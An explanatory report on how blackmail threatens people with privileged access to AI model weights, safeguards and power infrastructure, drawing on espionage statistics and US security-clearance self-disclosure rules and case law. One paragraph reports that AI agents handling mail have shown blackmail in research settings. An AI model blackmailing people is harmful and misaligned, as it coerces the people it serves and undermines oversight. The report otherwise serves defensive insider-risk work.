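# Reducing the blackmail exposure of people who control AI systems and infrastructure

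## How blackmail works on a person with privileged access

Blackmail is a threat to reveal something damaging about a person unless that person does what the blackmailer wants. It is a crime even where the revelation itself would be legal. For example, anyone may tell a wife about her husband's affair, but asking the husband for money to keep quiet is an offence. The standard example is a demand for money, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group may want what people who control AI systems or infrastructure can do through their jobs far more than cash.

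Employers can weaken such a threat by encouraging staff to disclose compromising facts before anyone else uses them and by promising leniency to those who do. They can also require two people for a dangerous action, or limit how much private information other people and AI systems can read. Which of these measures helps, and against whom, depends on how the threat works.

### The people and their powers

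*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which makes insiders a small minority of staff. Britain's National Protective Security Authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it widened the term to cover anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. The wider sense suits blackmail better because the target may be entirely loyal until the threat arrives, so in this report an insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. Privileged access is access that lets its holder do serious damage, such as copying an AI model or stopping a plant. American official definitions do not require malice either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that covers harm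 done "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes harm done by a blackmailed insider, who acts knowingly but against their own wishes.

The roles below matter most. The demands are hypothetical.

| Role | What a blackmailer could ask for | What a blackmailer could ask them to leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who can copy model weights | Send the weights to an outside server | Reporting a colleague's odd download |
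| Executives and reviewers who approve a release | Approve a model that failed its safety tests | Calling for another round of tests |
| Staff who maintain safeguards or monitoring | Exempt one account from the misuse filters | Following up an alert |
| Data centre operators | Let a visitor into the server hall | Repairing a broken camera |
| Control-room staff at a power grid or plant | Shut down a unit, or hand over remote-access credentials | Responding promptly to a fault |

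Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training a leading model takes vast computing power, data and skill, but a thief who has the weights can run it with some knowledge of its structure and comparatively little computing power, without restrictions or monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had already identified at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly.

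Seniority is a poor guide to who is worth threatening. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that executives often have the authority to override security controls and can explain away unusual access. Junior researchers work directly on training pipelines and weights, and attract less attention when they do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training by altering code. Few details are available, and nobody has suggested blackmail. In a better-documented infrastructure case, a single network engineer for San Francisco, Terry Childs, denied the city administrative control over parts of its fibre-optic network. That case did not involve blackmail either, but someone with a hold over Childs could have demanded the same thing.

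The demands in the last column of the table are at least as worrying as the dramatic ones. Ignoring an alert, for example, leaves little trace, and the person who did it can claim it was a mistake.

### Who might make the threat

Most lists of likely blackmailers start with states and organised criminals. Martin and Mercer argue that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence agency or organised crime, recruits and directs them. RAND's list of ways to obtain model weights includes extortion and bribery, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts how an attacker might obtain the techniques behind leading models. The experts rated human intelligence, which targets people instead of computers, as highly feasible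 for attackers at all five of the study's capability levels. That rating covers much more than blackmail, including the manipulation of people who talk too much. AI companies have begun to treat the danger as real. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes staff training about sexual entrapment by spies, and OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

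A colleague has fewer resources than a spy agency but often knows the target's life better, including who would be most upset by the secret. Someone who already knows the target's spouse and boss also has less work to do to carry out a threat. Some evidence suggests that this makes the threat more dangerous. For *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), the child-safety charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 young Americans, of whom 285 had faced threats over sexual images as minors. Those who knew the threatener in person were about four times as likely as those who knew the threatener only online to report that the person went on to leak images or personal information. The subgroups were small, and the result may not apply to engineers.

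The newest potential blackmailer is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files and a browser. An agent that handles a company's mail may come across a secret without stealing anything. Pistillo and colleagues list blackmail among the behaviours that AI models have shown in research settings, but caution that behaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use.

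### The parts of a threat

Suppose an engineer has hidden heavy gambling debts, and a criminal has bought the lender's records. The debts are the secret, and the criminal is its holder. The engineer's employer and spouse are the audience, the people whose reaction the engineer fears. The harm of exposure is the likely loss of the job and perhaps the marriage. The criminal demands a copy of the AI model's weights, which the engineer can supply. The blackmail works only if the engineer believes that handing over the weights will keep the criminal quiet.

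A criminal has leverage over an engineer only if exposure would harm the engineer, the engineer can do what the criminal demands, and the engineer believes that complying will end the threat. Exposing the engineer's debts does less harm if the employer already knows about them and has decided to accept them. Demanding a copy of the model weights is pointless if the engineer cannot copy them alone. An engineer who expects the same criminal back next month has little reason to give in today.

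### When a target gives in

A simple model makes these relations exact. Let H be the harm of exposure, in whatever units the target uses to weigh a ruined marriage against a broken rule. Let q be the probability of exposure after a refusal, and q' the probability of exposure after compliance, since the blackmailer may break the promise. Let C be the cost of complying, which includes guilt and the risk of prison. Refusal then costs the target qH on average, and compliance costs C + q'H. A calculating target complies when

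C + q'H < qH, or equivalently C < (q − q')H.

The second form is more useful. The difference q − q' is how much compliance reduces the risk, and multiplying it by H gives the largest demand worth meeting.

Suppose exposure of a secret would do the target 100 units of harm (H), and the probability of exposure is 0.8 if the target refuses (q) and 0.3 if the target complies (q'). Complying also does the target 40 units of harm (C), whether or not the secret comes out. The expected harm is 80 from refusing and 40 + 30 = 70 from complying, so the target complies. If H falls to 40 and the other values stay the same, the expected harm is 32 from refusing and 40 + 12 = 52 from complying, so the target refuses. The choice switches at H = 80. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for people who guard model weights.

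Small demands are still hard to stop. With H at 40, the target still gains by meeting any demand that involves a loss of less than 20. An engineer who would now refuse to copy the weights might agree to overlook an alert if the loss from doing so were 10, because the total expected loss would be 22 for complying and 32 for refusing. Reducing the harm of exposure limits what a blackmailer can demand, but small enough demands can still work as long as exposure would hurt the target and complying seems to make it less likely.

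The best figures on whether complying with a blackmailer prevents exposure come from a related crime, now common, in which criminals steal a company's data and threaten to publish it. The insurer Resilience analysed its own extortion claims for 2024 and 2025 in *The Ransom Dilemma*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*, the analysis found that stolen data leaked in 30–40% of cases after payment and in 40–50% after refusal. At the midpoints, payment lowered the chance of a leak by only ten percentage points. With those midpoints in the first example, and H still at 100, the expected loss is 75 from complying and 45 from refusing. The comparison is rough, because companies that pay may hold more sensitive data than companies that refuse, and because leaking customer records differs from exposing a person's affair.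 But it suggests that setting q' = 0.3 and q = 0.8 overstates how much compliance lowers the chance of exposure.

Targets decide whether to comply based on what they believe compliance will achieve. When police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, even when victims had paid. Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* describes this case and a 2024 campaign by another group, CL0P, which affected several hundred organisations, none of which paid. Companies can learn from payments that failed to protect other victims, often through negotiators who have seen many cases. A blackmailed engineer, acting alone, has only their own case to judge from and may well overestimate what compliance will achieve.

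Economists have asked why a blackmailer would keep quiet after being paid. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) assumed that the blackmailer need not carry out the threat if the victim refuses, and need not keep quiet if the victim pays. If exposing the victim would harm the blackmailer, the threat fails because the victim can see that the blackmailer would rather not carry it out. If exposure would benefit the blackmailer, the outcome depends on whether their dealings have a known end. If they do, the blackmailer has no reason to keep quiet after the last payment, so the victim won't make it. That leaves no reason to keep quiet after the payment before it, and so on back to the first. If the dealings can go on indefinitely, the victim may keep paying, because the hope of the next payment keeps the blackmailer quiet.

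A blackmailer can hope for future favours only while the insider has access, so the insider may fear transferring or resigning almost as much as refusing. A single theft of weights looks more like the case with a known end, though a foreign service that exposed its helper afterwards might also reveal the theft, so it has its own reason to stay silent. The service might also hesitate to expose an engineer who had refused, if doing so would reveal its operation. A calm target could take that into account.

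### Where each protection acts

Self-disclosure, telling an employer or vetting authority about a compromising fact before anyone else can use it, lowers H, but only with respect to people who already know. If someone has told only their employer about an affair, a blackmailer can still threaten to tell their spouse.

Data minimization means collecting, reading and keeping only the personal data that a task needs. It acts before the inequality applies, by lowering the chance that anyone holds the secret. An AI agent cannot use a message it never read as leverage, and burglars cannot use a file that the company deleted before they arrived.

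A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a dangerous action. This makes blackmail less worthwhile, though it may not reduce the target's fear. A blackmailer weighs the trouble and risk of making a threat against the value of what the target can deliver, and that value drops sharply if one engineer can't deliver the model weights alone. The rule does much less when the blackmailer demands inaction, because one person can comply without anyone else's help.

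A leniency channel, a reporting route that promises reduced or no punishment, gives the target a third choice. Let L be the harm to the target from using it, which combines the remaining punishment, the embarrassment, and the risk that the employer breaks its word. The target now picks whichever of the three options is least harmful to them. In the first example, the harm was 70 for complying and 80 for refusing, so the target would report if L were 50 but still comply if L were 75.

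Protections like these can also deter blackmailers from making a threat at all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how a threatener tries to judge in advance whether the target will yield, and notes that a target who yields may attract further threats from others. A blackmailer who expects staff to report threats therefore has reason to choose another target. In *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, Levmore and Porat apply similar reasoning to criminal law. They propose keeping the penalty for repeating a threat low, so that victims expect the blackmailer to return and therefore refuse the first demand. They rightly advise caution in applying this, because victims who pay anyway would have less protection from the second demand.

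### What the arithmetic leaves out

The inequality assumes that the person has time to think. Blackmailers try to deny their targets that time. Some extortionists, for example, try to hurry companies into paying by falsely claiming to hold stolen data. A panicked target can mistake a bad deal for the only option.

Shame belongs partly in H, but it also keeps people from using the third choice. An earlier survey, Thorn's *Sextortion*, covered 2,097 people aged 13 to 25 whom someone had threatened with sexual images. Among those who told no family member or friend, 84% said embarrassment or shame had stopped them, and 79% named fear of getting into trouble. A promise of leniency addresses the fear of trouble but does little about the shame.

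The model also assumes a single demand, but complying usually changes the next one. An engineer who copies the weights to keep gambling debts hidden now has a far worse secret, and the blackmailer has proof of it. If H rises from 100 to 200 while the probabilities stay the same, the largest demand worth meeting rises from 50 to 100. In the same Thorn survey, nearly two in three victims complied in the hope of ending the threats, and 68% of those who complied said the threats then became more frequent. The respondents were volunteers, overwhelmingly female and mostly under 18, so the percentage should not be applied to people with privileged access, but the pattern probably holds for them too.

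A blackmailer does not need a true secret. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 23% of victims had faced threats to pass off a picture of somebody else as them, and 13% had faced threats over a fake nude made with AI. An employee in that position has no past conduct to disclose, and careful handling of private messages would not have helped much. The threat's force depends on whether the audience would believe the forgery. An employer lowers H for all its staff by expecting forgeries and telling them so.

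Disclosing a secret does not protect against threats of violence. In the 2025 survey, 37% of victims reported threats of physical intimidation or harm. If someone threatens a plant operator's children, it does not help that the operator has told a security officer about an old affair. A two-person rule still helps, because the attacker has to frighten a second operator as well.

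## How often trusted insiders have been coerced

The best public evidence on coerced insiders comes from cases of American espionage. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study from the US Defense Department research centre PERSEREC, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people involved in espionage or closely related crimes. Coercion was the sole or main motive for five of them, all of whom started before 1980.

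The rate of five in 209 may be low because foreign services seldom use threats, or because employers had already turned away the people who would have given in to threats.

### How Herbig counted

Many of the 209 had convictions for spying, attempted spying or conspiracy. Herbig also included people who defected, died or received immunity before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, and unregistered foreign agents, if there was good evidence that they had passed on information or meant to.

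PERSEREC's researchers worked mainly from news reports, biographies and other published accounts. Coders classified each person's motives using a detailed codebook and ranked them when there were several, a ranking Herbig calls subjective. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime because spies tend to describe their motives favorably after arrest, but in some cases they had only a later explanation.

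Coercion here means pressure from another person, such as blackmail. Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States. Ingratiation means trying to please someone, often a relative, a lover or a handler (the officer who manages a spy). In each cell of the table, the first number is how many people had that motive as their only or main one, and the number in brackets is how many had it at all. The table leaves out two smaller categories, thrills and recognition.

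| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (41) | 47 (58) | 25 (37) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (17) | 13 (18) | 24 (30) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17) | 5 (22) | 10 (20) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (6) | 7 (12) | 7 (22) |
| Coercion | 5 (7) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |

Herbig reports coercion as a share of all the motives in each period. It makes up 7 of 100 motives before 1980, 2 of 129 in the 1980s and 2 of 134 since 1990. Someone with three motives is counted three times in those totals. Counted by person, coercion played some part for 10% of those who began spying before 1980 and for 3% in each later period.

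Even that 3% understates how often recruiters relied on pressure, because 60% of the spies who began since 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 16 of the remaining 27 or so, and family or friends recruited the rest. If both of the recent spies with some element of coercion were recruits, they make up about 7% of recruits. This is a fairer figure for an employer that wants to know how outsiders approach its staff, though it rests on two people.

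### Why the number fell

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. The Soviet bloc could threaten Americans' relatives in Eastern Europe until the Berlin Wall fell. Foreign services could also threaten to expose gay employees, who had less to fear as American law and society became more accepting. Only the second threat depends on a secret. Telling an employer about relatives in Eastern Europe would not have made those relatives safer, so self-disclosure might not have helped all five people in the table.

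Coercion was not the main motive for anyone who began in the 1980s either, when the Wall was still standing. That seems to conflict with this explanation, but it could easily be luck. At the earlier rate of five cases in 33 years, we would expect one or two in the 1980s, and if cases arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is about 22%. Over the 26 years from 1990, we would expect about four, and the chance of seeing none is about 2%, so the later drop is probably real.

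### What a low count can hide

Herbig's database includes coerced insiders only if they gave in and were caught. If T people receive threats, a fraction c of them comply, and investigators catch and publicly identify a fraction d of those who comply, the expected number of known cases is T × c × d. If investigators identify half of those who comply, five known cases could reflect ten threats with everyone complying or 500 threats with only 2% complying. Nobody can tell from the database which is closer to the truth.

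Screening could explain a low rate of compliance. The American government checks people for blackmail risk before giving them access to secrets, so the most exposed candidates may never have reached a job worth threatening them for. However, a growing share of recent spies held no security clearance, and coercion was not the main motive for any of them. This is weak evidence that screening isn't the whole explanation, because the group is small and some of its members were accomplices of a spouse with access.

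A later PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission and were arrested after November 1985. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology. The study also compared what was publicly known about each person's behaviour before arrest with the warning signs in the clearance rules. Signs involving sexual behaviour, finances, alcohol and drugs were among the least common, although blackmailers have traditionally exploited such problems. This leaves open whether screening had kept out people with these problems or whether the problems existed but stayed hidden, which is when a blackmailer can use them.

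Detection can also come very late. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army research centre in New Jersey, gave documents to an Israeli handler between 1979 and 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2008. Some people who began spying in 2010 may remain undetected for years to come.

However, a spy facing trial has good reason to plead coercion, which is a far more sympathetic motive than greed. If many of the 209 could have plausibly claimed it, more of them probably would have. The count of coerced people among known spies may therefore be about right, or even slightly high, though it leaves out people who resisted coercion or were never detected.

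These figures are also hard for AI developers to use. About nine in ten of the cases involve national security information, usually classified, and Herbig's breakdown by type lists only one case of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign country). An engineer threatened into ignoring an alert, or a reviewer threatened into approving an unsafe model, would not appear in the figures at all.

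### Evidence from other countries and from nuclear sites

Other American counts agree with Herbig's, though they include many of the same spies. *Treason 101*, a government summary of earlier espionage data, describes recruitment by coercion as rare. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, found that money was the primary motive in 55.4% of Cold War cases, and their chart of motives by decade has no line for coercion.

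European cases offer a more independent check. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI, studied 70 people convicted of spying by courts in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, their motives included pressure as well as money, ideology and dissatisfaction with an employer, but the researchers found no case in which a recruiter used substance abuse for blackmail. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* also reports that recruiters coerced some of the 70, often with threats. Breached.company's summary of the study reports that 41 received money. None of these accounts gives a matching figure for coercion, so the European data show that it still happens but not how often.

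According to Breached.company, the Russians threatened one of the coerced spies, an Estonian officer, with a fabricated rape allegation. The officer was probably Deniss Metsavas. The Moscow Times' *Two Estonians Convicted of Spying for Russia* (2019) reports that a court sentenced Metsavas to 15.5 years in prison and his father to six, in a case that involved passing secrets to Russian military intelligence for more than a decade. If the allegation was invented, vetting him beforehand would not have uncovered it.

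Conviction counts also depend on how hard each country looks for spies. Estonia, with a population of well under two million, accounts for 19 of the 70 convictions. It had almost half of Europe's counterintelligence convictions between 2011 and 2021, according to an earlier Swedish report cited by The Record. Russia may well concentrate on Estonia, but Estonia also tries unusually hard to catch spies. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway that encrypted apps and outdated laws make spying very difficult to prove, and that the known cases are only a small part of the total.

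For infrastructure, there is less evidence, only a handful of cases. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams reviewed seven insider incidents at nuclear and radiological sites. Money was the motive in five of them, and the amounts were often small. One Russian worker stole enriched uranium because he wanted a new stove and refrigerator. In two of the seven incidents, colleagues knew and kept quiet, either because someone coerced them or because they excused the culprits. At the Russian isotope plant Elektrokhimpribor, workers excused the culprits by saying there was no other way to make money. A study that records only the thief's motives would miss colleagues who were coerced into silence.

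### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence professionals often sum up the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list is a useful inventory of what a recruiter can try, but it doesn't show how often coercion works, and it makes the motives look more separate than they are.

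In Herbig's data, coercion was a motive for 11 of the 209 spies and the only motive for four of them. Of the 11, four began spying in 1980 or later, and all four also had a stronger motive.

Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, became vulnerable to blackmail by Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for China, though nothing in Herbig's account suggests that Kuo ever threatened him. Kuo befriended Bergersen, took him to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. He asked for public reports, and later for restricted and classified ones. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money, a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better job. But from the first classified document onwards, Kuo could have ruined Bergersen by exposing him. Bergersen plainly understood the danger. A hidden FBI camera filmed him worrying aloud about going to jail if anyone found out, while Kuo tucked folded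 banknotes into his shirt pocket.

Other recruiters do use such a hold. Røseth describes Ukrainians who agree to small jobs that seem unrelated to Russian intelligence, and whose handlers later use those jobs against them. Handlers may start with money or friendship and turn to coercion only when the recruit tries to stop.

Recruiters often do better with kindness than with threats, even when they have found a damaging secret. According to a CIA study that Herbig quotes, good handlers reward and reassure their spies to keep them spying for as long as possible. A frightened spy makes mistakes and may confess. The weakness that exposes someone to blackmail also often makes them easy to bribe. Aldrich Ames, one of the most damaging spies in the CIA's history, said he had wanted $50,000 to clear his debts. A foreign service that discovers such debts can threaten to reveal them, but if it pays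 them off, it gains a grateful helper whose spying soon becomes a much worse secret that it can threaten to reveal later.

### Whether the past is a guide

One reason to expect more coercion is that it now takes less effort. Finding a compromising fact about one engineer used to take surveillance, an informant or luck. AI systems can now search years of stolen messages for hundreds of employees, and can produce convincing false evidence where they find nothing. Targets are also easy to contact. Breached.company describes Chinese intelligence officers who posed as academics or consultants to approach thousands of Germans on LinkedIn, and automated Telegram accounts that recruited young Europeans for Russia.

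But those campaigns relied on offers, such as the Telegram accounts' promises of cryptocurrency for sabotage or surveillance jobs. AI also makes flattery, false friendship and small payments easier to use, so recruiters will choose coercion more often only if coercion improves relative to these alternatives. Threats have a drawback that AI does not obviously remove. A person who refuses a blackmailer has a strong reason to call the police, unlike someone who turns down a vague consulting offer and may forget about it.

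Past predictions also call for some caution. *Technological, Social, and Economic Trends That Are Increasing U.S. Vulnerability*, an earlier American study, identified ten trends that were giving insiders more opportunity and motive to spy, including easier data storage and more contact with foreigners. Those two trends continued, but Herbig's data show no matching surge in spying. About 74 people began spying in the 1980s alone, compared with 67 in the following 26 years. Late detection explains part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

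Threats could be a more attractive way to recruit AI staff than they were for Herbig's spies. Many AI staff are well paid, and spies usually receive little. Among the 50 people in the most recent group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing and only three received $100,000 or more. Such sums would hardly tempt a senior researcher, who may have a great deal to lose from exposure. However, a government that badly wanted a leading model could offer millions.

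The task a recruiter wants done may matter more than the insider's salary. Handlers are patient with spies whom they need for years. FOI's researchers see recruiters using more people for limited assignments, and told Nordic Defence Sector that the recruiters do not care whether these people get caught. Copying model weights can be a single act, after which the thief needs nothing more from the engineer and so has much less reason to keep the engineer calm and loyal. This is the best argument that coercion could account for a larger share of future cases than of past ones. Threats will probably become more common in any event, because approaching strangers keeps getting easier, but so will bribes and false friendships.

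## How security clearances use self-disclosure

American security clearances are the best-documented attempt to protect people from blackmail by having them disclose their secrets first. Before the government lets anyone handle classified information, it investigates any debts, arrests, foreign ties and private conduct that a hostile intelligence service could exploit. It also expects people with clearances to report many later events themselves.

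The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which hears disputed cases involving defence contractors, said that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). That figure includes many people who had nothing awkward to admit, so it should only partly reassure a nervous applicant.

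### From questionnaire to decision

An applicant starts with a questionnaire, which for decades has been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It covers matters such as past jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and arrests. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, is replacing SF-86 and two other forms with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The new form has separate sections for marijuana and other illegal drugs, and revised questions on mental health, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) counts only a little over 300 completed forms between April and June 2026, and the target for using the new form in all vetting is September 2027.

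The SF-86 has no questions about affairs, as the trade website ClearanceJobs points out, so they tend to come out during the investigation that follows. Investigators check records and interview the applicant, and may ask whether any sexual behaviour could expose the applicant to coercion. They can also hear about an affair from the other person in it, who may have expected the applicant to leave a spouse.

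Investigations for high-risk positions took an average of 82 days in the same quarter, against a target of 45. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of these investigations, on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Another service already automates the final decision in simple cases, so people start work weeks sooner. An applicant who admits to something complicated presumably misses out on the faster decision, which gives applicants a small reason not to disclose.

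An official called the adjudicator then decides whether the person may hold a clearance by applying Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. Directive 4 has 13 guidelines on subjects such as finances, alcohol and foreign influence. Each lists circumstances that raise a concern and others, called mitigating conditions, that can outweigh it. Adjudicators also weigh nine general factors, including "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress". Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. However, adjudicators can approve someone with a warning, or make an exception if the agency can manage the risk.

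If the Defense Department intends to deny a contractor's employee a clearance, it sends the employee a statement of reasons. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) check these statements, and in one recent year they rejected 90 out of 1,024 as factually or legally wrong. The employee can then ask an administrative judge to decide, either at a hearing or from the written record, and the losing side can go to DOHA's Appeal Board. DOHA publishes the decisions without the applicants' names. The decisions show in unusual detail how officials treat other people's secrets, but they cover only the small minority of cases that are disputed.

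### After the clearance

Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, which means automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. In *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told contractors in April that periodic reinvestigations would end and that everyone must submit an updated questionnaire every five years. By June, continuous vetting covered 78% of the people it is meant to cover, and the Performance Accountability Council rated progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to the checks were delayed. The council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028.

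Record checks are good at finding arrests and unpaid loans, but they are unlikely to find an affair with a neighbour or a gambling debt to a friend. The old reinvestigations gave many clearance holders another interview, where such things could come up. Without those interviews, the government probably depends more on people disclosing them voluntarily.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* (Security Executive Agent, 2017) sets out what clearance holders must report. The Director signed it in December 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. All clearance holders must report private foreign travel, contact with foreign intelligence services and close relationships with foreigners. Those with access to secret information must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems.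 Those with top secret access must report all of this plus marriages, live-in partners, foreign bank accounts and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Clearance holders must also report certain problems in their colleagues, such as heavy drinking or unexplained wealth. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

These lists include attempted blackmail but not an affair with another American. The report must include who made the attempt, when and how, and what information they wanted. The rule covers only attempts to obtain classified information or other information that the law protects from disclosure. It would not cover a threat meant to make an engineer ignore an alert or shut down a power plant, although the engineer would still have to report any suspected contact with a foreign intelligence service, and agencies can add their own rules. An AI developer that copied Directive 3 would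 need to extend this rule to cover threats meant to make staff act or fail to act.

How much people disclose also depends on the consequences of disclosing. In August 2026, the FBI stopped automatically rejecting some job applicants with past prostitution encounters and began to consider the circumstances, according to Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution* (2026). Automatic rejection gives applicants a reason to lie, so the change should bring more honest answers.

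A federal employment rule from June 2026 could have the opposite effect on existing staff. It lets the government take action against employees as unsuitable for federal work because of misconduct after they were hired. Pederson and Mencin (2026), in *OPM’s new suitability authority blurs the line*, expect that it could change how agencies respond to problems found through continuous vetting, depending on how willing the government's personnel office is to use it. Employees who report their own misconduct may now risk their jobs under this rule, as well as their clearances.

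### How Directive 4 describes leverage

Three of the guidelines in Directive 4 deal directly with the danger that someone could put pressure on a clearance holder.

| Guideline | What raises a concern | What can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| E: Personal conduct | Conduct, or hiding conduct, that leaves a person open to exploitation, manipulation or duress | Correcting an omission or falsehood promptly, before anyone confronts the person with the facts; taking positive steps to reduce or end the vulnerability |
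| D: Sexual behaviour | Sexual behaviour that makes a person vulnerable to coercion, exploitation or duress | The behaviour no longer gives anyone a basis for coercion; it is strictly private, consensual and discreet |
| B: Foreign influence | Foreign ties that create a heightened risk of pressure; conduct, especially abroad, that a foreign power could exploit | Promptly reporting contacts, requests or threats from foreigners, as the agency requires |

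Guideline E is the broadest. It covers any "vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation, or duress" by a foreign intelligence service or anyone else, even if nobody has made a threat. Its examples include legal activities that could damage a person's standing at home, at work or in the community if they became known.

Under Guideline D, discretion counts in the applicant's favour, even though keeping a secret is what makes it useful to a blackmailer.

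Paragraph 2(f) applies when a security concern arises about someone who already has a clearance. Adjudicators consider whether the person reported the matter voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and completely, and sought help where appropriate. They also consider whether the problem is likely to be resolved and whether the person's behaviour has changed. In the same paragraph, the Security Executive Agent tells them to consider suspending the clearance while they decide. A voluntary report therefore counts in the person's favour but doesn't guarantee that they can keep working. In a case the Department of Defense (2010) published, a contractor's employee immediately told his employer why the government had suspended his access. He worked for almost another year, then went on unpaid leave to await a decision.

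### Removing an audience and showing honesty

One purpose of disclosure in this system is to reduce the harm that exposure could do. Once the government knows a person's secret, a blackmailer can no longer threaten to reveal it to the government. How officials learned the secret hardly matters for this purpose, so an admission made under an investigator's pressure works as well as a voluntary one.

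Disclosure is also evidence of honesty. The government wants people who will own up if they mishandle a classified document, and someone who volunteers an embarrassing fact seems more likely to do so. If someone admits a fact only after an investigator has produced the evidence, the government learns little about what that person will do when nobody is looking.

The wording of Guideline E reflects this difference. A person gets credit for correcting an omission only if they act before anyone confronts them, but they can get credit for reducing a vulnerability even after that.

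The two purposes can lead to different answers in the same case. ClearanceJobs discusses a man who had an affair for about 24 years and told his wife only after he received the statement of reasons. The judge found that he had mitigated the concerns. The website's commentator disagreed completely, arguing that he had confessed only because his clearance and job were at risk. The commentator is probably right that the confession was poor evidence of honesty, but after it a blackmailer could no longer threaten to tell his wife.

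A confession can also come too late to count. In another case, a man appealing to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals said his wife now knew about his extramarital relationship. The disclosure did not help him because the office's Appeal Board cannot consider new evidence.

Even full and early disclosure does not excuse the conduct. Guideline D covers criminal behaviour and poor judgment as well as vulnerability to coercion, and any one of these can be enough to refuse a clearance. Someone with nothing left to hide may therefore still be refused as unreliable.

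### What judges have decided

In *ISCR Case No. 24-01134*, Hyams (2025) granted a clearance to a 58-year-old scientist who had told an investigator about a month-long affair in 2002. Nobody else in his life knew, and he did not want his wife to find out. The Defense Department's lawyer argued that this secrecy left him open to blackmail. Before deciding, the judge emailed the scientist to ask whether the woman was American and whether he would give up national security information to keep the affair secret. He replied that she was American and that he would not give up such information.

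The answer to the second question is weak evidence, since anyone who wanted a clearance would give it. Judge Hyams's other reasons were better. The most important was that 23 years had passed since the affair without any sign of another. The affair was also brief and legal. The scientist probably wanted to spare his wife's feelings, and Hyams saw no remaining threat to his reputation or legal position. Hyams also credited him with candour for telling the investigator, and with discretion for telling nobody else.

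Self-disclosure worked for the scientist, but his case might not encourage his colleagues to do the same. The government's whole case against him came from one paragraph in the summary of his interview. If he had said nothing about the affair, he would probably have avoided the dispute. Instead, he waited more than 16 months after the interview for a decision.

Murphy (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01165*, refused a clearance to a man who had paid for sex repeatedly between 2009 and October 2023, while married. He worked in the defence industry for much of that time. He acknowledged the conduct after an investigator confronted him with information about it. By then there was little left for a blackmailer to reveal, because his wife had left him and, he said, had told their children. He also promised to inform his security officer if it happened again.

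The judge accepted that the mitigating condition on coercion applied at least in part. The man still lost because the conduct was illegal, had continued for years and was fairly recent. He offered no references or evidence of counselling, and he chose a decision on the written record, so the judge could not question him. The case shows that a fact can lose most of its value as leverage and still be treated as evidence of poor judgment.

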